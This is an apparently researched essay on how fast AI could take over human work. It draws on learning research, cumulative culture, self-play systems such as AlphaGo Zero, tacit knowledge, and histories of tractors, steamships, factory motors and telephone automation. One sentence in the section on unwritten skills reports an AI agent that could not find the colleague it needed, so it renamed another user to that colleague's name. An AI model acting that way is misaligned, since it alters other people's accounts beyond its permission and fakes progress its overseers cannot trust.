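In 2000 Jitendra Sharma and colleagues reported rerouting the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual part of the brain do, and the ferrets could see with them, though less well than usual. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* cites this as evidence for a general learning mechanism, and adds that some blind people navigate by making clicks and listening for echoes, which they process partly in brain regions that sighted people use for vision.

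Both cases concern the senses, so they don't show that people also learn curiosity, fear of strangers or interest in what others think. A mind may need some of these traits to learn well.

Engineers have copied a few features of the brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the brains of cats and found cells that respond to lines. Their work inspired image-recognition networks that apply the same small detector across a whole picture. Networks trained on photographs develop similar line detectors, so nobody had to copy those. The *transformer*, the 2017 design behind today's language models, owes much less to neuroscience. It lets a network use any earlier word in a text directly when predicting the next one.

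Engineers haven't built a model that can learn from as little language as a child does. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13. DeepSeek trained the model R1 is built on with 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, since children also learn by seeing and touching things, and the model learns subjects that children don't, such as tax law. But it suggests that the brain's design still gives people an advantage in work that offers few examples to learn from.

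### How culture builds on itself

*Cumulative culture* is knowledge that grows because each generation builds on the improvements of the one before, until it contains more than anyone could work out alone. Maxime Derex and his colleagues reproduced this growth on a small scale in an experiment discussed in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. They gave French students a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, and asked them to arrange the weights so that the wheel rolled down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each student saw the previous student's last two attempts, then made five of their own.

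The researchers ran 14 chains of five students. The average time fell from about 29 seconds for the first students to 25 seconds for the last, and the best possible time was about 23 seconds. To test whether the students understood the wheel, the researchers asked them ten times which of two wheels would roll faster. The first students scored 4.6 on average and the last scored 4.5, so the wheel had improved without any improvement in the students' understanding of it.

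In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels didn't improve any faster. Students who inherited a theory about one cause of speed, such as keeping the weights near the axle, understood that cause better and the other one worse. They mostly built wheels that fitted the theory, so they had little chance to discover what it left out.

The cognitive scientist Olivier Morin objected that imperfect understanding is still understanding, since the students avoided arrangements that were bad in every way. Robert Boyd, who worked on the experiment, still thinks the evidence as a whole favours accumulated culture over individual reasoning. The wheel in the experiment, with two things to get right, is far simpler than a canoe. But the result is encouraging for machine intelligence, because it means that machines could inherit a good design without first understanding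 why it works.

Preserving knowledge may require a large population. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the isolated Tasmanians then lost some of their skills because they had fewer people to learn from. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record soon afterwards.

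In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Copying is difficult, so a typical learner falls short by an amount α. But results vary, with a spread of β, and now and then a lucky learner does better than the person they copied. The more learners there are, the better the luckiest one is likely to be. If *N* people can learn from one another, average skill changes in each generation by

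−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

If α is eight times β, about 1,700 learners are enough to keep the skill steady. A harder skill, with α nine times β, needs about 4,500, and one with α ten times β needs about 12,000. Tasmania may have had around 4,000 people when Europeans arrived. With these made-up values, they could have kept the easiest skill forever but would gradually have lost the other two.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the history. They say bone points are the only type of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. The model also assumes that learners copy the best person available,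 whereas children in small societies seem to learn mostly from their parents. When Vaesen and his colleagues simulated learning only from a parent, population size no longer affected skill. Of the eight studies they found that tested population size alongside another explanation, such as environmental risk, only two supported Henrich.

Henrich and several co-authors replied that the critics had ignored evidence linking population size to language complexity and innovation rates. Morin, in a comment under Cognition and Culture's *Article for December*, agreed with Henrich's side that people tend to copy techniques that work, but also found some of the criticism relevant. Tasmania is a single case, and even the size of the loss there is disputed, so it can't support much of the argument.

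The laboratory evidence is better. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) describes an experiment that began with a generation of experts. When later participants had fewer people to learn from, their skill fell faster and settled at a lower level. Muthukrishna and Henrich call a society's network of learners a *collective brain*. They argue that most inventions come from lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas, and note that at least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan.

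They say a collective brain is more inventive when it has many people to learn from, accurate copying, and variety in what people try. AI systems could do very well on the first two, since a company can run thousands of copies of a model that share a skill exactly. Variety is more of a problem, because copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* warns that models are most accurate about whatever is common in their training data, which could make a culture more uniform. It suggests having models with different perspectives debate one another.

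### Copying what people wrote down

Pretraining copies recorded knowledge as a by-product of prediction. To predict the next word after "the capital of Burkina Faso is", a network needs some trace of "Ouagadougou" in its parameters, which it acquires by training on enough pages about the city. It picks up methods of reasoning, styles of writing and human biases such as framing and anchoring in the same way.

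In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter if it sees each fact around 1,000 times in training, and about half as much if it sees each fact 100 times. By their estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the facts in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Machines can therefore inherit common knowledge more easily than rare knowledge. In 2023 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that the model BLOOM answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when its training data contained around ten relevant documents, and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000. Newer systems can partly make up for this by searching for the rare document, if it's online.

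The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans accept that models can do all this but deny that this makes them intelligent agents. Their 2025 article on cultural and social technologies compares large models to print, markets and bureaucracies. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, so a manufacturer can respond to a shortage of tin without knowing what caused it. Similarly, a language model sums up an enormous amount of writing and lets people rework it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is getting help from thousands of earlier job applicants.

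They argue that intelligent agents also act on the world, revise their beliefs when they turn out to be wrong, and invent new goals. Without people who do this, there would be nothing new to copy. Models recombine stock phrases and stereotypes, which Farrell's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* describes as the products of people's past experiments with the world. In *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Farrell and Shalizi repeat the view and call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

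If they are right, machines can inherit recorded knowledge but will depend on people to add to it. This would not protect most jobs, because few people are paid to discover anything. The 2025 article points out that earlier technologies of this kind displaced clerks, typists and people who did calculations by hand.

Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul have suggested that models may learn more than patterns in text, picking up some knowledge of how the world works from the structure of the tasks people give them. Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject this in *LLMs don't know anything*, partly because they think Yildirim and Paul mistake a model for an agent. Even if researchers agreed on what counts as knowledge, an employer still wouldn't know whether a system can find anything new.

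A more practical reply is that the 2025 article describes training incompletely. It says large models "simply sample and generate text and images". That is a fair description of a model after pretraining, but reinforcement learning can also reward a model for results that no person has written down. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, goes further. Language models suggest changes to a computer program, and an automatic test keeps the ones that help, much as the students with the wheel tried many variations and kept the good ones. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, which dated from 1969, needed 49.

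People chose the problem and wrote the test, as Farrell and his colleagues could point out, but most employees also work on problems that someone else chose.

### Starting without human examples

The clearest case of a machine doing without human knowledge comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in about 160,000 games between strong human players, and got 57 percent of the moves right. It then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

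AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, used no human games. Starting from random moves, it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, DeepMind's strongest program that had learned from human games.

AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning from a given position. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. After the game, training adjusted the network to bring its suggestions closer to the moves favored by the simulations, and its estimates closer to the actual outcome. The improved network made the next simulations more useful.

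Machines can evidently reach the same knowledge as humans by a different route. The program rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals had developed over centuries, and later dropped some of them for its own. It learned ladders, a simple way of chasing stones across the board, surprisingly late, although human beginners learn them in their first lessons.

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It trained on chess for nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself on about 5,000 specialised chips. Someone who played one-hour games day and night would need 5,000 years to play as many. AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 and losing 6.

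Self-play suited these games because their rules are exact, so a computer can simulate them perfectly with little computation. They also have a clear score, and even random play eventually produces a winner to learn from. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that experienced researchers could list the assumptions that made AlphaGo's problem easier, while outsiders were tempted to think that a machine that could do this could do anything. DeepMind soon removed one of those assumptions with MuZero, which planned ahead using its own learned predictions instead of the rulebook, though it still needed a game to play and a score at the end. By contrast, a manager who tries out a new pay scheme can't reset the company and try another, and may never find out whether the first one worked.

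DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, without human-written examples of reasoning, though the model still drew on other knowledge inherited from humans. It attempted problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and an automatic check rewarded correct answers and the right format. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, and it began to write longer solutions and recheck its own steps. Its reasoning was also hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek used a few thousand readable examples when it trained R1.

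The "Zero" is misleading because R1-Zero began as a model that had already trained on those 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly of human writing. Zichen Liu and colleagues found that the model showed signs of checking its own work even before the reinforcement learning. Yang Yue and colleagues compared other models before and after similar training. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved at least as many when given hundreds of attempts. This suggests the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable, though other researchers have reported that longer training can add new ones.

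A model with no pretraining would write random characters and almost never produce a correct answer for the training to reward. The same difficulty applies to Absolute Zero, a 2025 method in which a model sets its own programming problems and learns by solving them. That model had also first learned from human text.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, predict that AI systems will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from the results of their own actions. They claim that knowledge from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" in mathematics, coding and science (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us*), and that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data" (quoted in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents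 across the web*).

Silver and Sutton also argue that imitation limits a machine to the beliefs of its time. A model trained on what people thought 5,000 years ago might explain physics in terms of spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would use Newton's laws. People got beyond these ideas by testing them against the world. Their best example of a machine doing something similar is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more. In 2024, AlphaProof and a second program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

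Like Go, formal mathematics has exact rules, and a program can check every proof. For everyday life, Silver and Sutton propose learning from measurements such as heart rate, sleep and exam results, which arrive much more slowly. If it takes three months to see whether a piece of health advice worked, a system with a million users would get 4 million results a year. It would need 11 years to collect as many results as AlphaZero got from chess in nine hours, and users would receive bad advice while it learned.

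Investors are willing to fund the idea. *Learning from experience* (2026) reports that Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and that the company's first funding round was said to be around $1 billion, the largest ever for a European startup. But the leading general-purpose systems all still start from human text.

### Skills nobody wrote down

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded using published articles alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and those people often didn't know which details mattered.

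A machine can sometimes learn this kind of skill from recordings of people at work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested what to say next. The assistant had learned from past conversations, without anyone having to explain the skill to it. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. The least experienced gained about 30 percent and the best gained very little, which suggests that the assistant was passing on what the best workers already did.

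Manual skill leaves fewer records, so someone usually has to make them. In 2023 Tony Zhao and colleagues had people steer a pair of robot arms through delicate tasks such as fitting a battery. With about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, the robot could do some of the tasks alone 80 to 90 percent of the time. But each set of demonstrations covered one task at one table, while a job like plumbing means working in a different kitchen every day.

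Office work depends on another kind of unwritten knowledge, about who knows what and how the company does things. Frank Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a simulated software company, with simulated colleagues, to test AI agents. The best agent in their first tests, in late 2024, completed 24 percent of the tasks. One agent couldn't find the colleague it needed to ask, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's.

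Better models released since then also do worse when they have to work out the context themselves. In 2025 OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations to compare AI output with a human expert's work, without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the cases, and newer models have raised that share. But the task instructions were detailed, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut them to less than half their length, so that it had to figure out more of what was wanted.

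In early 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on projects they knew well. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools. METR thought one likely reason was that the tools lacked the programmers' unwritten knowledge of the projects. In February 2026, it reported that newer tools probably did save time, but that the effect was hard to measure because many programmers were avoiding tasks they would have to do without AI.

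In SkillsBench, a 2026 test of AI agents, people wrote short guides containing knowledge the agents lacked. These guides raised the agents' success rate by an average of 16.2 percentage points. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering, perhaps because programmers already publish so much about how they work. Guides that the models wrote for themselves didn't help on average.

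The agents could therefore use this knowledge but not supply it. This protects workers only until someone writes it down in a good guide, and employers have a strong reason to ask for one.

### Institutions fitted to people

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, describe political, legal and scientific institutions as products of cultural evolution that help groups make better decisions than a crowd would. A machine can use many of them without copying them, for example by reading a price or citing a court ruling.

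Some institutions even suit machines. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and lost money. In a second trial, Anthropic used newer models and made them follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering a customer. The shop did much better. Language models forget things, as people do, and Anthropic concluded that bureaucracy matters because it provides a kind of institutional memory.

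But the newer shopkeeper was also ready to agree a price in advance for a large delivery of onions, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The law was on record, but Claude didn't look for it.

Responsibility is harder to hand over to machines than knowledge is. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. A court can take away a doctor's licence or make a company pay damages, but it has no comparable way to hold a chatbot to account.

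This protects whoever signs off the work more than the people who do it. One accountant could sign accounts that software had prepared for a hundred clients, as long as the accountant accepted the blame for mistakes. Governments can also change the rules. In January 2026, Utah began a trial that lets an AI system renew some repeat prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, once doctors have reviewed the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

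| Kind of heritage | What machines have copied | What they have rediscovered | Neither so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain design | A few features, such as using one detector across a whole image | Line detectors like those in the visual brain | Learning a language from under 100 million words |
| Recorded knowledge | Most facts and methods that many people have written about | Corner sequences in Go | Much rare knowledge, unless a system can look it up |
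| Unwritten skill | Skill that shows in recordings, as in customer support | Playing strong chess and Go without examples | Much of what a workplace takes for granted |
| Institutions fitted to people | Checklists and other written procedures | Little or nothing | Personal legal responsibility |

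## How quickly past technologies were replaced

According to premise 4, better technologies replace worse ones quickly. This claim applies to technology in general, so we can test it against the history of older machines. Tractors, steamships, factory motors and automatic telephone exchanges each took decades to replace something that had worked well for a long time, though the reasons differed.

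### How to measure a takeover

A new technology's share of a use tends to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users switch. The S-shaped line that this traces over time is a *substitution curve*. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed an equation for it. Let *f* be the new technology's share and *t*<sub>0</sub> the year in which it reaches one half. Then

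ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>).

The fraction *f*/(1 − *f*) is the ratio of new to old, and in the equation it grows by the same percentage every year. The ratio rises from 1 to 9 when the new technology has 10 percent of the use to 9 to 1 when it has 90 percent, an 81-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so going from 10 to 90 percent takes 4.39/*k* years. Fisher and Pry called this the takeover time.

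Farm tractors are a good example because the data on them are unusually complete. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode (2001) estimated how much of the pulling power on American farms came from tractors rather than horses and mules.

| Year | Tractors' share of power | ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) | Share on the best-fitting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 10.8% | −2.11 | 12% |
| 1930 | 40.0% | −0.41 | 34% |
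| 1940 | 64.8% | 0.61 | 66% |
| 1950 | 87.7% | 1.96 | 88% |
| 1960 | 96.6% | 3.35 | 97% |

The best-fitting line has *k* = 0.133, so the ratio of tractor power to animal power grew by about 14 percent a year. The halfway point falls around 1935, and the takeover time is 4.39/0.133, or 33 years.

The curve fits well in hindsight, but it would have given a poor forecast at the time. A forecaster in 1930 who drew the line through the first two points would have expected tractors to supply 79 percent of the power by 1940, but they supplied only 65 percent.

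*The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Peterka and Fleck, 1978) lists takeover times for the 17 substitutions to which Fisher and Pry fitted the equation. Detergent took about 8 years to replace soap in Japan, while synthetic fibres took 58 years to replace natural ones. Nine of the 17 took at least 26 years. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri) cites similar figures from a study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. It also cites faster cases, such as hybrid corn at 4 to 12 years, and slower ones, such as steam locomotives at 54.

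These lists leave out the technologies that never caught on, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a newcomer is to win. The equation also has every newcomer that starts to win eventually taking the whole market. Fisher and Pry put margarine at half of its market in 1957, with a takeover time of 56 years, which would have given it 90 percent by 1985. Instead, Americans went back to butter, and since the mid-2000s they have eaten more butter than margarine.

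The equation also does not explain why *k* is high in one case and low in another. Explaining the difference requires a closer look at what people were waiting for.

### Horses and tractors

Companies sold the first gasoline tractors in 1902. According to White, in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, they weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds. By the First World War, Henry Ford was selling a small tractor for under $1,000. It ploughed very well, but its wide steel wheels and low body made it useless for weeding between rows of growing corn or cotton, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses for the rest of the year.

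International Harvester solved this problem in the mid-1920s with the Farmall, a light tractor that stood high enough to drive over growing crops. Later improvements included rubber tyres in 1932 and a hitch in 1937 that kept the plough level on uneven ground. White dates the settled design of the tractor to about 1938, 36 years after the first sales. Farmers adopted the improvements much faster than they had adopted the tractor itself. Olmstead and Rhode report that the older type fell from 92 percent of domestic sales in 1925 to 4 percent in 1940, and that 95 percent of new tractors had rubber tyres within six years of their introduction.

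In 1940, 23 percent of U.S. farms had a tractor, and about four-fifths of those farms also kept horses or mules. The takeover looks slower when measured by farms instead of horsepower, because large farms bought tractors first. Tractors supplied half of the country's farm power by around 1935, but half of farms didn't have one until around 1951. The growth in the share of farms with a tractor between 1930 and 1959 implies a takeover time of about 45 years, compared with 33 years when measured by horsepower.

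Economic historians long thought that farmers had been too slow to buy tractors. Studies of running costs suggested that many farms without a tractor in the 1920s would have gained from one, and researchers attributed the delay to scarce credit, small farms or the way landlords organised plantations. Manuelli and Seshadri tested whether any such obstacle was needed to explain the delay. They built a model in which farmers can rent any machine and always choose the cheapest mix of tractors, horses and labour, then ran it with the actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960.

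Manuelli and Seshadri's model reproduced the slow S-shaped rise of the tractor without assuming any obstacle to adoption. Changes in tractor quality and farm wages drove the rise. The quality of the average tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, fell by half in the next four years and doubled in the 1940s. Horses need more labour than tractors do, so low wages favoured horses. When Manuelli and Seshadri held wages at their 1910 level, the model had about 30 percent too few tractors by the late 1950s, and when they held quality at its 1910 level, the shortfall was severe.

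The model's fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Manuelli and Seshadri estimated how easily tractors can replace horses from the same data the model then reproduced. They also adjusted farm productivity so that total output matched the actual figure every year. But wages plausibly did affect how quickly farmers switched to tractors, which would mean that whether a machine is better can depend on the wages of the workers it replaces.

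Olmstead and Rhode argue that horses and their feed became cheaper as tractors spread, which helped horses compete with them. Manuelli and Seshadri, however, found that fixing horse prices at their 1910 level made hardly any difference to the spread of tractors, because the animal's price was a small part of the cost of using it. Their test did not cover feed prices, so it answers only part of Olmstead and Rhode's argument.

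Olmstead and Rhode also point out that the number of horses is a misleading guide to farmers' decisions. A farmer with a healthy six-year-old horse may keep working it long after deciding never to buy another. Suppose every farmer had decided on the same day to switch to tractors, but kept each horse until it wore out before replacing it. If working horses lasted 15 years and their ages were evenly spread, tractors would still have taken 12 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. Part of the 33 years therefore passed because farmers kept using horses they already owned.

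Profit also explains much of the variation between other technologies. Stokey's *Technology Diffusion* (2018) examines how fast 12 industrial innovations spread within their industries. An innovation's profitability and the investment it required relative to a typical firm's assets account for most of the difference in speed, once each industry has its own baseline.

### Steam and sail

Steamers were running on rivers and short sea crossings by the 1810s, but in 1860 they still made up only about 10 percent of the tonnage on the British register. They reached about 41 percent in 1880, 63 percent in 1890 and 90 percent in 1910, a takeover time of roughly 50 years. As with tractors, the speed of the takeover depends on the measure. Steamers didn't have to wait for the wind, so they made more voyages a year. By a common rule of thumb, a ton of steamship did three times the work of a ton of sailing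 ship, so steam would already have been doing about two-thirds of the work in 1880.

The economic historian Knick Harley showed in 1971 that steamships took over the shortest routes first and moved on to longer ones as their engines came to burn less coal. A steamship has to carry its own fuel, which takes up space that could hold cargo. A hypothetical ship might hold 3,000 tons of coal and cargo combined and burn 40 tons of coal a day to cover 240 miles. On a voyage of 3,000 miles it would need 500 tons of coal, leaving room for 2,500 tons of cargo. On a voyage of 12,000 miles without refuelling it would need 2,000 tons of coal, leaving room for only 1,000 tons of cargo. An engine that burned half as much coal would let the ship carry 10 percent more cargo on the short voyage and twice as much on the long one.

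Engineers greatly reduced steamships' coal use in the 1860s with compound engines, which use the same steam twice, and again in the 1880s with engines that use it three times. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, shortened the voyage from Britain to India and gave steamers more places to take on coal. Steam therefore became better than sail at different times on different routes, half a century earlier across the English Channel than on the voyage from Australia.

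Sailing ships also improved during this period. Builders gave them iron and then steel hulls, and equipment that let fewer sailors handle more sail. Some writers have concluded that the threat from steam spurred these improvements, and the idea that competition from a new technology leads an old one to improve is called the *sailing ship effect*. If the effect is common, substitutions should take longer than an initial comparison of the two technologies would suggest.

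Historians have since questioned the example that gave the effect its name. John Howells argued in 2002 that the effect is rarer than management scholars assume. Sandro Mendonça argued in 2013 that much of the improvement in sailing ships came before steam threatened them on long routes and had other causes, such as cheaper iron and growing trade. The improvements did delay steam, but they might have happened without competition from it.

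### Factories built around a shaft

Thomas Edison opened his power station on Pearl Street in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1919 and reached about four-fifths by the end of the 1920s, a takeover time of about 30 years. The economist Paul David described this shift in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when many people wondered why computers had done so little for productivity.

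In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. The shaft had to turn even if only one machine was working. Owners built their factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, with frames strong enough to hold the shafts. They placed machines by how much power each needed rather than by the order of the work.

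The first factories to go electric mostly replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but little else. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then be light single-storey buildings, with machines arranged in order of production and cranes overhead where the belts had been. One department could stop for repairs without stopping the rest.

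These gains required a new building, and few owners would demolish a sound factory to save on belts. Fast-growing industries that needed new factories anyway were among the first to adopt the new layout. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design for it. David found that the growth in factory motors could statistically account for about half of the sharp acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, four decades after Pearl Street. That is a correlation over a single decade, and factories were changing in other ways too. Still, an owner who bought a motor in 1900 and saw little benefit was right about the benefit, because the motor was already good enough but the building wasn't designed to take advantage of it.

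### Telephone operators

Almon Strowger applied for a patent on an automatic telephone switch in 1889. Such switches let callers connect themselves by dialling, instead of asking an operator to plug one line into another. Small independent companies soon installed them, but AT&T, the largest American company for most of the twentieth century, began automating only in the late 1910s and didn't close its last manual exchange until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T took so long.

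Telephone operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, and Feigenbaum and Gross found that the company had built nearly all its other activities around them. This made connecting calls harder to automate than such a narrow, repetitive task might seem. To replace the operators, AT&T had to replace customers' telephones with ones that had dials and give people numbers that a machine could use. Customers also had to learn to do part of the operator's job themselves, and in 1927 AT&T made a silent film to teach them. The company started to automate only after it had adapted the switch and its own organisation to each other.

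Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, probably because manual switching gets harder as a network grows. A town with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible pairs of callers, while a city with 10,000 has about 50 million, too many for one switchboard, so a call may have to pass through several operators. AT&T automated smaller markets as the equipment improved and those markets grew.

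Mechanical switching spread slowly across the American telephone network, but the change within a city was sudden, because an exchange could switch over in a single night. AT&T mechanised more than half of the network between 1920 and 1940, with cities switching at different times. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* uses these sudden, staggered changes to study the effect on workers, comparing young women in cities that had switched with those in cities that had not.

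Telephone operation had been one of the most common jobs for American women, and automation eliminated most of it. Yet women who reached working age afterwards were no less likely to have a job. Offices hired more typists and clerks, and restaurants and other services hired more people too. But ten years after an exchange was automated, the women who had been its operators were more often in lower-paid work or not working at all.

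This evidence is encouraging, but it covers one occupation. The new jobs, including typing and restaurant work, existed because nobody had yet automated them. The evidence doesn't show what would have happened if machines had taken over those jobs in the same years.

### Newer technologies spread sooner

All these cases except the steamship are American, and most of the world got the machines later. In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but newer technologies have arrived much sooner. Steam and motor ships took more than a century on average, and the internet took less than ten years.

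Part of this trend may be an illusion. The data ended in 2003, so a technology from the 1980s could not show a 60-year lag, and countries that hadn't yet adopted it couldn't add a long lag to the average. But the drop is too large for this to explain all of it. Mobile phones were available in Kenya within about two decades of their launch in rich countries, while many Kenyans never got a landline.

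An adoption lag measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, which can happen long before it displaces anything there. Comin and Martí Mestieri found that technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap between those countries in how much people use them has widened. Faster arrival is therefore good evidence that a new kind of machine would soon be available almost everywhere, but weaker evidence that it would soon do most of the work.

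### Jumps in performance

Progress is *lumpy* if it comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones. Some people expect AI to take over quickly because they expect a sudden jump in what it can do. AI Impacts, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), tried to determine from history how often such jumps happen, which is a separate question from how fast people adopt a technology.

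The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier pace. In their example, a technology scores 600 and has been gaining 2 points a year. Five years later, a new version scores 800. The extra 200 points would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took only 5, so the jump is worth 95 years. By 2020 they had examined 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. They found ten events that clearly brought more than a century's progress at once.

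AI Impacts chose trends in which it expected to find large jumps, partly by asking the public for suggestions, so its results don't show how common such jumps normally are. About a third of the 38 trends contained a jump worth more than a century of progress, and AI Impacts treats that share as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Even in these trends, jumps of that size accounted for only about 14 percent of progress on average.

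*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, several of which had little effect at first. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship from the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds and lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, represented about 2,000 years of earlier progress in the speed of sending a short message. Sending 98 words took 16 hours, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after a month, and the next working one came eight years later.

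Aircraft also made a sudden jump in speed decades before they overtook ships. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, a jump equal to more than three centuries of progress at the previous rate. Ships still carried most transatlantic passengers until the late 1950s. A technology can also overtake its rival without a sudden jump. AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, although those programs went from losing to strong amateurs to beating every human player.

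Gradual progress can also look like a jump when a technology must pass a threshold before it becomes useful. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't speed up Atlantic crossings until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace notes that with enough range, the Wright brothers' first plane would have been only about six years ahead of the speed trend for ships. Many jobs may have a similar threshold. An assistant that makes a serious mistake every hour needs constant supervision, but one that makes a serious mistake every month might not, so a steady fall in errors could produce a sudden rise in usefulness.

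Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, jumps matter mainly as a warning that more fast progress is coming.

### Machines that can do engineering

The pace of these takeovers is consistent with premise 4 only if "quickly" means within a working lifetime. But people had to improve each machine and rearrange the work around it, for example by designing the Farmall tractor and deciding where to put lathes once they ran on electric motors, and they did so at human speed. A purpose-built mind that could compete for most office work could presumably do some engineering and planning too, including on itself.

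How much time a faster mind would save depends on how much of the delay was spent thinking. International Harvester tested the Farmall in Texas in 1923 and sold it widely from 1925, and greater intelligence would not have made the cotton grow faster. Farmers also waited for wages to rise and for horses to wear out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the tractor's 33 years went to design work and half to waiting. A mind that did the design work a hundred times faster would cut the takeover to about 17 years. In reality the designing and the waiting overlapped, but the waiting would still limit the time saved, as in Amdahl's law, where the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits the speedup from extra processors.

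Some of the other causes of delay may be weaker for software. A company can install a program at every branch on the same day without constructing a new building. A system that reads ordinary English can work with the emails and forms an office already has, whereas Strowger's switch was no use to a customer without a dial. But the operators' history suggests that even a simple task is hard to automate if it is tangled in Hanson's sense, and most office jobs are more complicated than connecting a call.

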